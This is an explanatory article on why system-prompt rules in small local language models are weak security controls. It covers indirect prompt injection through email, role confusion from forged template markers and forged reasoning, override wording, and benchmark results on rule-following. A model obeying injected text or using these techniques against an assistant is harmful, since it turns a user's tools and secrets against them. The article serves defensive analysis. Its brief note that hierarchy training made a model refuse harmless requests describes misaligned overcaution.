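# Prompts as security controls in small local language models, and when the system must be divided instead

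## Small local models and the rules people give them

A small local model is an open-weight language model with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters that people run on their own computer or phone. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and "open-weight" means that the developer publishes them for anyone to download. Programmers who build an assistant on such a model steer it with written instructions, and many include their security rules among them, such as "never reveal this password" or "never send mail without asking." A rule of this kind is a prompt-level control, enforced only by the model's tendency to follow instructions.

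### What people run, and why

Memory limits how large a local model can be. At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill 16 GB. Compressing them to 4 bits reduces that to about 4 GB, usually with some loss of quality. The smallest models fit on a phone. According to ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*, the 1.7-billion-parameter text model in Liquid AI's LFM3 series, released on 27 October 2026, needs about 1 GB at 4 bits and suits jobs such as sorting e-mail and calling tools. Inkling 2 Mini, a 26.4-billion-parameter model, also runs locally but is too large to count as small here. Its weights take about 20 GB, and it needs a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory, according to the Russian news report *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026).

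Several families of models were available in this size range in late 2026. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested attack defences on 15 open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (4 and 9 billion parameters), Mistral AI's Ministral 3 (8 billion), IBM's Granite 4.2 (8 billion) and three sizes of Google's Gemma 4. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) presented the largest of those three, with 12 billion parameters, as a laptop model in June. IBM released its Granite model in August, and the model card, *Granite-4.2-8B* (IBM, 2026), recommends it for tool calling and agents, two terms explained below. OVHcloud's Olala mini, released in November, has 7 billion parameters and runs on an ordinary desktop processor. The five models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, also from November, range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, but they are base models for research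 on training, not finished assistants. Two other recent models are above the range. The first model of Alibaba's next generation covered in IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* (4 December) has 35 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion, as its name indicates.

Clyburn (2026), in *The state of open source AI models in 2025*, names two groups of users: hobbyists with their own hardware, and organisations that need AI on their own premises. Reasons to run a model locally include privacy, since the text need not leave the machine, and being able to work without an internet connection. Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2* describes a medical model that developers can run where the patient data already are, and a small version for phones that works entirely offline. Cost is another reason. ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model* relays a claim that the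 French search engine Qwant cut its running costs to about a third by switching to Olala mini. Farabet and Lacombe (2026), in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, put the Gemma family past one billion downloads in August 2026, though this is not a count of users.

None of these reasons concerns attackers. Running a model at home keeps the owner's data away from a cloud provider, but does not by itself protect the owner from an attacker who sends them an e-mail.

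### Context, tools and prompt injection

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text it can read while producing one answer, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can hold. A completion is one run of the model over one context, ending in one output. The model's weights do not change between completions, so if an assistant appears to remember last week's conversation, some program has copied that conversation back into the context.

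The system prompt is the part of the context in which the developer gives the model instructions, such as a role, a tone and a list of rules. It comes before the conversation. The software joins the system prompt, the user's messages and everything else in the context into one sequence of tokens, using a rule called the chat template. Training gives the system prompt some priority over the rest.

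A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes functions in its context, and the model can then output a tool call, which is structured text containing a function's name and arguments. An ordinary program reads this text, runs the function and adds the result to the context. A read call only fetches data, such as the latest e-mails. A write call changes something, for example by sending a message, making a payment or deleting a file. An agent is a model that repeats this process in a loop, choosing its next call based on the last result.

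Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its operator's instructions. In the direct form, the user types it. In the indirect form, it sits in material the model reads on the user's behalf, and the user may never see it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first account of the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They point out that researchers had previously assumed the attacker was the user. They argued that an application which feeds retrieved text to a model blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing a stranger's text becomes comparable to running a stranger's program.

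They also classified the ways such text can reach a model. An attacker can put it on a web page and wait for a search to fetch it, or e-mail it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. Users sometimes bring it in themselves by copying a passage from a website into the chat. An attacker can also hide the text in an image, or use a short first instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Their most relevant remark for local models is that even an offline model that retrieves personal files is open to this attack if someone can tamper with the files.

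### Secrets, conduct and actions

Developers use system prompts for security in three ways, and a failure costs something different in each.

Some people put a secret in the prompt and tell the model not to reveal it. In *The Open Source AI Security Series*, a 2025 guide for developers, Jekels builds a small web application around a local Llama 3.1 model whose prompt contains a password and an order never to disclose it. Jekels does this as a demonstration and warns that sensitive information does not belong in a prompt at all. The rule only makes sense if the password is in the context, so the model has access to it in every completion, including when a stranger asks for it. If the password leaks, the owner can change it but cannot undo the disclosure.

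Others want a rule of behaviour, for example that a chatbot should discuss only one subject, or answer in a certain tone. Developers designed prompts for this use. Apple's *Prompting an on-device foundation model* is a guide to prompting the company's own model, which is not open-weight but has the same size limits. Apple advises short, direct commands, emphasis through words such as "must" and "do not", and repetition of key instructions at the end. It also warns that "Unreliable prompts break easily when conditions change slightly", referring to ordinary use in which nobody is trying to break anything. When such a rule fails, the chatbot usually gives an off-topic or rude answer, which may be embarrassing but is seldom dangerous.

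The third use is to limit actions, with rules such as "send nothing without confirmation," "pay only known recipients," and "delete no files." A failure here has effects outside the conversation, because a program carries out whatever call the model produces.

In all three cases, the sentence in the prompt makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. A security boundary is a limit that holds whatever the attacker writes and whatever the model outputs. For example, if an assistant should write only to family members, a developer can say so in the system prompt, or can program the sending function to refuse any address outside a list of four. With the list in place, no message goes to a fifth address even if the model produces a call to send one. Xu and colleagues apply the same test to their own defence, writing that its guarantee "holds whatever instructions the model follows".

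A rule that strongly influences a model and fails only once in a hundred attempts may still be inadequate, because attackers choose how often to try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 63%. Real attempts are not independent. A model set to give its most probable answer will respond to the same text in the same way each time, so the attacker has to vary the wording. Jekels notes that free tools do this automatically, running a range of known attacks several times. Jekels also thinks that training a model to resist attacks only makes them more difficult.

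### The household assistant

One example will serve throughout. A woman runs an assistant on an 8-billion-parameter model on a computer at home. Anyone in the house can type to it on a tablet in the kitchen, which has no login. The assistant has two tools: a read call that fetches her e-mail, and a write call that sends messages in her name. Its system prompt contains the four-digit code of the burglar alarm, because she sometimes forgets it, and three rules:

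- Tell the alarm code to nobody but the owner.
- Talk only about household matters.
- Send a message only when the owner has asked for it.

Two sorts of people can attack this system. One is a visitor who stands in the kitchen and types to the model directly. The visitor can try as often as time allows, read every answer and adjust the next attempt. The model cannot check who is typing. In Jekels's demonstration, a prompt that reserved the password for the administrator failed as soon as the user claimed to be the administrator. The model can also leak the code without writing it out. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible combinations, and fourteen truthful yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one.

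The other attacker is anyone who has the owner's e-mail address. This person never sees the tablet and has to wait until the owner asks for something harmless, such as a summary of the day's mail. The attacker's text then enters the same context as the alarm code, and the model reading it can send messages. Greshake and colleagues described this combination in 2023 in personal assistants that read e-mails containing instructions, access personal data and send e-mails accordingly. They added that an assistant that both reads and sends mail could spread the malicious text to the owner's contacts, as a computer worm does. Even without the sending tool, an e-mail could make the assistant summarize the other messages falsely.

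The example leaves out an intruder who controls the computer, because that person could open the system prompt file and read the code in it, and no design of the assistant would prevent this. The owner, the tools and the software count as trusted. Xu and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions. In their study, the attacker controls any text in the data that read calls return, and the user is trusted. For the household assistant, the user can be trusted only when the owner is typing.

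### AgentDojo and its three measures

To compare defences, researchers need somewhere to attack agents without causing harm. The experiments described below most often use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications filled with invented data. Its four environments are an office workspace with e-mail, calendar and cloud storage; the chat service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank.

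Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals, such as having the agent send a security code to a foreign address. The software pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, so *Workspace*, with 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, has 240 cases.

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
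|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These numbers are for the first version. Xu and colleagues used version 1.2.2, which has the same number of user tasks but 949 pairs. They measure attack success on 929 of those pairs because the other 20 share a goal that requires only a sentence in the final answer, not a tool call.

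In one test run, or episode, the agent receives the user task and begins to call tools. The software has put the attacker's text into a marked gap in the data the tools return, such as the body of an e-mail or the text of a file. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that this text sits inside realistic content, not simply at the end of a tool's answer. Once the agent has finished, a fixed program checks the result, for example whether the bill has been paid or the code has been sent out. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a second language model as judge, because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge.

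These checks give three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task despite the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the attack had no side effects.

Suppose someone tests the household assistant in this way, pairing 10 user tasks with 4 attacker's goals to make 40 pairs (the numbers are invented). Without attacks, the assistant completes 7 of the 10 tasks, a benign utility of 70%. The attacker succeeds in 8 of the 40 attacked episodes, an attack success rate of 20%. In 22 episodes the assistant completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's goal, a utility under attack of 55%. In the other 10 it does neither.

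Attack success means little without the other two figures, because an assistant that garbles every tool call would score 0% and still be useless. This is a real risk with small models. Xu and colleagues mark models that complete fewer than 10% of tasks both with and without attacks, and attribute their low attack success to inaction. AgentDojo offers a further check, which is to give the agent the attacker's goal openly, as if the user had asked for it. If the model can't complete the task even then, its failure under attack is not evidence of resistance.

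The rate also depends on the attack used. If a second wording succeeds in 6 of the 40 pairs, including 3 where the first failed, an attacker who can use the better wording for each pair succeeds in 11, or 27.5%. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes score a collection of attacks this way. An adaptive attack, revised against the defence it faces, can do better still, so the result for one fixed text is a lower limit on what a determined attacker would achieve.

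AgentDojo covers the e-mail from a stranger well. Its user is always honest, so it has no case like the visitor in the kitchen, and evidence on that attack has to come from other experiments.

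## How a system instruction reaches the model

Suppose the owner of the household assistant asks it to summarize the day's mail. The program behind the kitchen tablet stores the conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its role. The system message holds the alarm code, the three rules and the descriptions of the two tools, and the user message holds the request. In this list, the labels make clear which text came through which channel.

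### From messages to one sequence

When the chat template joins these messages into one sequence of tokens, it puts role markers around each message. These markers are usually special tokens that don't occur in ordinary writing. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) reproduces a conversation in the format of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. In that format, one marker opens each message, the role's name follows as a plain word, a second marker introduces the text, and a third ends the message.

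The table below gives a simplified template for the owner's request, without the closing markers.

| Part of the sequence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Marker: system message begins | Chat template |
| Alarm code, three rules, descriptions of the tools | Owner |
| Marker: user message begins | Chat template |
| Request for a summary of the day's mail | Whoever is typing on the tablet |
| Marker: model's message begins | Chat template |
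| Call to the tool that fetches mail | Model, in its first completion |
| Marker: tool result begins | Chat template |
| Text of the e-mails | Anyone who has written to the owner |
| Marker: model's message begins | Chat template |

The first completion ends with the tool call. After the program has added the mail, the second completion continues from the last marker.

To continue the sequence, the model computes a probability for every token it could produce next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. If the sequence so far is *x* and the answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, the probability of the whole answer is

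P(*y*₁ … *y*ₘ | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₘ₋₁).

A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. The default in llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, is 0.8, according to the server documentation that Debian distributes. At that setting, the same sentence can produce different answers, so an attacker whose prompt fails may succeed by repeating it.

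In the formula, the system prompt is part of *x*, along with the e-mails. All the tokens pass through the same weights. A role marker affects the result only as far as training has taught the model to respond to it, and no step in the computation checks the answer against the owner's rules. A well-written e-mail can therefore lead the model to break the rule about sending messages.

Ye and colleagues recall that an early language model, when asked a simple sum, might reply with another question because it was just continuing the text. People therefore typed labels for the user and assistant roles into their prompts, and developers later replaced these labels with special tokens that the software inserts. The roles became a security measure only after that, when they also came to indicate how far the model should trust a text.

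### Training a model to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a systematic way to teach models this ranking. They argued that prompt injection works because models often give the developer's instructions no more priority than text from users and strangers. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. Their hierarchy ranks the system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier outputs and finally the results of tools.

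The model should still follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher ones. A chatbot that sells cars should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should not become a gardening adviser. Wallace and colleagues call the request for Spanish aligned and the request for a gardening adviser misaligned, and they built training examples for both kinds.

For aligned instructions, they had a language model write requests with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them up. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained a model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it could not continue.

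To produce the right answers for this second group in tasks such as summarizing a text, they temporarily added a system message telling the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases in which GPT-4 judged that the injection had worked anyway, then trained the model on the remaining answers without the extra message. For web searches, they trained a separate model to write injections and rewarded it for those that confused the target. They treated every instruction in a search result as misaligned, which they saw as a simplification to refine later.

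Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained only on general skills. Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. They had deliberately left some types of attack out of the examples, including attempts to extract a password from the system prompt, and resistance to these also improved, by up to 34%. But the model more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless requests that looked like attacks. Writing the hierarchy into the system prompt, without the training, gave much weaker protection.

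The password result is encouraging for the household assistant because it shows that a model can learn to protect a kind of secret its training examples did not cover. But the training adds no separate check, and the tests used fixed sets of attacks rather than adaptive ones. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

### Role confusion

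A model that has learned this ranking still has to identify which text belongs to which role. To study how it does this, Ye and colleagues used what they call role probes, simple classifiers that estimate the probability of each role from the model's internal activity at one token. They trained the probes on 250 passages of ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in the markers of each role in turn. Because the text was the same for every role, the probes could only learn how the markers affect the model's internal state.

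They then ran a conversation about growing tomatoes through gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they wrapped the entire conversation in user markers. The model's internal state depended on how the text was written and hardly at all on the markers.

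A larger test used 200 conversations and four models. It imitated an indirect injection by putting user-style text inside the markers for a tool result. If the model relied on the markers, the probe should classify this text as tool output.

| Model | Probability of "user", correct markers | Probability of "user", tool markers | Probability of "tool", tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
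| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

To test whether this matters for attacks, they hid one fixed command in web pages that an agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize. The command told the agent to upload a file of secrets. They surrounded it with 212 framings. Some explicitly stated that the text came from the user, while others imitated the chat templates of other models. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. The relationship held among framings that claimed the same role.

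The same confusion affects a model's own reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer and rely on it in the answer. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, written in the target model's style, to harmful requests. Models that had complied with 0–4% of such requests complied with between 17% and more than 80% after the change, depending on the model. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When they rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary prose with the same content, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

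For system prompts, position mattered more than style, at least in gpt-oss-20b. Unmarked text at the very start of the sequence registered almost entirely as system text, while a correctly marked system prompt 100 tokens later registered as system text with a probability of only 5%. Even a system prompt at the start scored lower with each further token. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why long system prompts lose priority. If so, rules that an owner keeps adding at the end would have less priority.

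They conclude that models resist injections by recognizing familiar attacks rather than by identifying where a text comes from. This goes somewhat further than their data. Tool markers lowered the probability of "user" in every model. In another experiment, commands hidden in web pages scored 51% for "user" and 33% for "tool", so the confusion was far from complete. Injections without forged reasoning failed at least 98% of the time in every model except gpt-oss-20b, where 26% succeeded. Memorized patterns may explain this resistance, but the experiments do not rule out that the markers contributed. The probes covered only models with about 20 billion parameters or more, so we can only infer that an 8-billion-parameter assistant has the same weakness.

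### Imitated structure in smaller models

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, June 2026), a robot study, included smaller models. In its simulation, a robot's software passes the words on an object's label to a language model, which answers with a movement command. The label sends the robot to zone A, and the attacker adds text to send it to zone B. Dorzhiev tried three wordings, 100 times each. One was an open instruction to ignore the model's earlier instructions. Another started a new line and imitated the heading of a system message, and the last put the attacker's order between imitated template markers.

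| Model | Parameters | Explicit override | Imitated system heading | Imitated template markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

The Qwen model and the smaller Llama model resisted the open override every time, but failed every time when the text imitated the structure of a message. Dorzhiev suspects that training taught them to recognize typical override phrases, but did not test this. That explanation would fit Ye and colleagues' view that models learn to recognize familiar attacks.

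The study's evidence is weaker than 300 runs per model would normally provide. Dorzhiev set the temperature to zero, so running one wording 100 times gives little more information than running it once. The wordings that imitate structure also contain instructions to abandon the task, so the effect of structure is hard to isolate. In another experiment, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Dorzhiev had the attacks spoken aloud and then transcribed by speech recognition software. This garbled the imitated markers completely, but the attack succeeded in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 61 of 100 for the intact text. The attack therefore did not need a faithful imitation of the markers, at least in that model.

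The table also cannot isolate the effect of model size. Dorzhiev cautions that the models differ in family, training and hosting provider as well, and that there is only one model per size class. The results do show that a model with 70 billion parameters can fail against an attack that one with 8 billion resists. The robot also differs from the household assistant in that its legitimate order and the attacker's order arrive in the same message, so the role markers could not have helped the model tell them apart.

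### Where local software adds risks

On a home computer, the owner or the owner's software decides how to assemble the sequence. By default, llama.cpp's server takes the chat template from the model file's metadata. The owner can instead choose one of 50 built-in templates, including four for Llama 2, or supply a custom one. A mismatched template surrounds the rules with markers the model was not trained on, so any priority it has learned for its own system marker may not carry over. A custom template may also lack a system role. The rules then have to go into the user's message, where no marker separates them from what a visitor types.

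Programs can also bypass the template. One of the server's interfaces, "/completion", accepts a prompt as plain text, token numbers or a mixture of the two. It doesn't take a list of messages with roles, so the calling program has to add any markers itself. Ollama, another program for running local models, has a "raw" option that also applies no formatting. A developer who uses either and joins the rules and the user's words without adding markers leaves out the only signal meant to separate them.

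Writing the request to such a server gives a person more control than typing on the tablet. In Ollama's interface, a request can replace the owner's system message and template. By default, the llama.cpp server continues the last message in a request if it has the model's role, so the caller can write the beginning of the model's reply. The visitor should only be able to fill in the text of a user message. If the tablet's software passes on unchecked requests, the visitor can also choose the roles.

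A marker that a visitor types inside a user message becomes indistinguishable from a real one if the software joins everything into plain text before converting every marker into the special token. Removing the model's own markers from the visitor's text would prevent this but would not stop imitations. Of the framings Ye and colleagues tested, imitations of a user message in another model's format were among the most likely to register as user text.

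Long inputs can also fill the model's context. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default context is about 4,000 tokens on computers with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, although Ollama recommends at least 64,000 for agents. If the household assistant's system prompt and tool descriptions take 500 tokens and an average e-mail takes 300, twelve e-mails would fill the default context.

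What happens when a conversation exceeds the context depends on the software. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, a lesson from a third-party course, explains that Ollama drops the oldest messages without an error and keeps system messages where it can. If this is right, the rules will usually stay in the context, but the owner's request may be dropped before the fetched mail because it is older. The model would then have a stranger's e-mail without the question it was supposed to answer. An owner can avoid this by setting a larger context and having the program count tokens before each completion.

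Compressing the weights to 4 bits might also weaken a learned ranking. Ye and colleagues found role confusion in the gpt-oss models, which they ran in the recommended format that stores most of the weights in about 4 bits. They had no uncompressed version for comparison, so it remains unknown whether compression makes role confusion worse. An owner who has tested a rule on the full model should test it again on the compressed one.

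### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can type a command of their own and the database will run it. This attack, SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old and has a dependable remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database treats that text only as a value, whatever it contains.

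Wallace and colleagues modelled their work on the history of SQL injection, which they note ended where programs stopped treating user input as privileged instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rejected the comparison in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that a database processes commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions, or marking which text is data, is an attempt to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete remedy.

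The household assistant's list of messages resembles a parameterised query, with the rules in one field and the e-mails in another. But the chat template then joins these fields into one sequence, and all of it influences every token of the answer. This is like separating a database command from its value, then pasting them back together just before running the command.

To summarize an e-mail, the assistant has to take account of what it says, including any instructions, because the owner may well want to know that the school has asked her to return a form by Friday. The model must include that request in its summary without acting on it. A database doesn't face this problem because it can store a name without interpreting it.

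David C's claim that models make no distinction between instructions and data needs some qualification, however. The computation does not impose a distinction, but Wallace and colleagues showed that training can teach a model to behave as if there were one, and Ye and colleagues used probes to detect roles inside the models they tested. An attacker can still forge the cues on which this learned distinction depends. Later sections cover training methods that aim for a more robust separation, which Ye and colleagues treat as an open research problem. David C doubts that any such method will be complete.

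He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into misusing its special privileges by someone who lacks them. Ordinary deputies can be fixed, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to plan as if an attacker who gets text into the model has direct access to its tools, and to limit those tools with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. In the household example, the owner would have to consider what could happen if anyone who knew her e-mail address could read her mail and send messages in her name.

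## Keeping a rule or a secret when the user pushes against it

The visitor in the kitchen should be the easier of the household assistant's two attackers for a model to resist. The owner's rules are in the system message, the visitor's text is in the user message, and the chat template marks both correctly. A model trained on the instruction hierarchy has seen many such conflicts. Researchers have tested how well models handle them, first with harmless rules about answer format and then with passwords.

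### Rules that contradict the user's request

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests simple conflicts between the system message and the user message. It combines 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of contradictory instructions. In one pair, the first instruction asks for at least ten sentences and the second for fewer than five. In another, one asks for English and the other for French. The rest concern capital letters, the number of words and the use of certain keywords. The system message contained one instruction, and the user message contained the other together with the task. Each case was also run with the two instructions swapped, for a total of 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 cases. A program checked which instruction each answer satisfied.

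With a single instruction and no conflict, the six models complied 74.8% to 90.8% of the time, depending on the model and how elaborate the prompt was. The table gives the results for the short prompts. In the two conflict columns, an answer counts only if it satisfies the system message's instruction and not the user's. For the last column, Geng and colleagues added a sentence to the system message telling the model to always follow the system message's instruction.

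| Model | One instruction | Conflict | Conflict, with added emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |

Because every pair appears in both orders, a model that ignored the roles and always preferred, say, English to French could score 50%. Llama-8B scored 6.8%. Some of its answers satisfied neither instruction, but a score this low suggests that it favoured the user's message. That message also contained the task, which might have given the user's instruction an advantage, but repeating the task in the system message left Llama-8B's score almost unchanged, at 6.6%.

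Across all the conflict settings, Llama-8B averaged 10.1% and Llama-70B 16.4%, so a model almost nine times as large was only slightly better. GPT-4o mini averaged 45.8% and the larger GPT-4o 40.8%.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a wider range of conflicts. Its benchmark has 3,538 examples in nine tasks, seven of which involve conflicts between the system message and the user. The other two involve instructions in tool results, which the next section covers. Each model did the tasks in three settings. In the reference setting, all the instructions were in one user message. In the aligned setting, they were in separate messages that agreed. In the conflict setting, a lower-ranking message contradicted a higher-ranking one.

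| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |

All the open-weight models in this table are large. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that the larger models in a family generally did better in all three settings. Splitting the instructions into separate messages, even without any conflict, often lowered the smaller models' scores by more than 10 points. Moving rules into a small model's system message can therefore make its ordinary answers worse. But size helped more with ordinary instructions than with conflicting ones, so in most families the gap between the aligned and conflict settings was wider for the larger model.

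In 87% of failures on the rule-following tasks, models followed only the user's conflicting instruction. They seldom mixed the two instructions or refused to answer. The most recent message had a particularly strong effect. In two-turn conversations, the average score was 59.5 when only the earlier user message contradicted the system message, and 17.7 when the latest one did too.

### Stricter wording tends to win

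Zhang and colleagues also varied how firmly they worded the instructions. In one task, the system message contains an instruction to extract the verbs from a text, while the user asks for a Spanish translation. The strict version of an instruction adds that the model must output nothing else. The table gives average scores for following the system message.

| Task | Both mild | Only system strict | Only user strict | Both strict |
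|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting information | 31.8 | 37.1 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| Generating text | 28.3 | 50.6 | 10.4 | 24.5 |
| Classifying text | 25.9 | 47.0 | 21.5 | 38.8 |

The models were more likely to follow an instruction when it was worded strictly, whoever gave it. If they had ranked instructions by source, the user's choice of words would have made little difference. Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour undesirable because tone should not decide which instruction a model follows.

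The first two columns suggest that firmer rules help, and they do as long as the user is polite. But a user can write just as firmly as the owner, and in two of the three tasks the system message did worse when both sides were strict than when both were mild. The user also writes second and can try stronger wording after each refusal, while the owner's rule stays the same.

### Results for newer models

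The models in those two studies date from around 2024. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 more recent configurations in *IH-BENCHMARK*, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. Across 499 conflicts between system and user messages, the models followed the system message 84.6% of the time on average. Closed models averaged 88.7% and open-weight models 78.6%.

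Much of what looks like great progress since *Control Illusion* comes from differences between the tests. GPT-4o averaged 40.8% in *Control Illusion* and 70.0% across IHEval's conflicts, but scored 85.7% in McCauley and colleagues' conflicts between system and user. Percentages are therefore comparable only within one benchmark.

Within IH-Benchmark, the open-weight models vary widely:

| Model | System rule kept |
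|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, with reasoning | 91.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 56.4% |

Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the smallest open-weight model in the study, did far better than a Qwen model with nine times as many parameters. It uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token (hence "A4B"), but the computer still has to hold all of them in memory. McCauley and colleagues ran both Gemma models on their own server in a 4-bit format, so compression to 4 bits does not rule out good results. They did not compare these with the uncompressed versions.

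Compliance also depended on the type of rule. Models told to discuss only one subject complied 97.1% of the time, which is encouraging for the assistant's rule about household matters. They followed rules against disclosing customer data or raw tool output 82.0% of the time. They obeyed a ban on one named tool in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. The assistant's third rule is harder to follow than either ban because it allows a message if the owner has asked for one, and the model cannot verify that the owner is the person typing.

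McCauley and colleagues also tested three versions of each system rule against the same direct requests. A plain statement of the rule held 78.3% of the time. Adding clauses telling the model to ignore attempts to override it raised this to 93.2%. When the rule also prescribed the exact words of a refusal, the average fell to 85.0%, but the model passed only if it both kept the rule and used those words, so some failures may have been harmless refusals in different words.

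Indirect requests were slightly more effective than direct ones at getting models to break a rule. If a rule forbids a certain word, a user can ask the model to say it, or can ask an innocent question whose natural answer contains it. Models complied with the system message 85.8% of the time under direct requests and 83.1% under indirect ones. Each request was fixed in advance and fitted in a single user message, so these scores do not measure how well the models would resist a user who keeps trying.

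### Missing a rule and ranking it wrongly

A model can break a rule because it overlooked the rule, or because it considered the rule but put the user's request first. The answer may be the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) examined the written reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*.

Suppose a visitor asks the household assistant for help with a crossword. If the assistant never mentions the rule about household matters in its reasoning, or misstates it, Kariyappa and Suh would call this a failure to identify the instruction. They would call it a failure to resolve the conflict if the assistant mentions the rule but concludes that the visitor's wish comes first. They used a language model to sort the failures, and caution that written reasoning is not a perfect record of what happens inside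 a model.

One study took conflicts from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system message and the conflicting request. Longer conversations generally led to more failures. In the rule-following tasks, when there were no extra exchanges, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed mostly because it ranked the instructions wrongly. As the conversation grew, a rising share of its failures came from missing the system instruction. In the security tasks, which include attempts to extract a protected string, its failures mostly came from recognising the rule but ranking it wrongly.

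In a separate test, the system message told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept the rule in 61.7% of cases with one exchange inserted before that request, and in none with eight. When Kariyappa and Suh asked the same model directly whether the two instructions conflicted, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length, so it could still find the rule in its context even when it no longer applied it while writing an answer.

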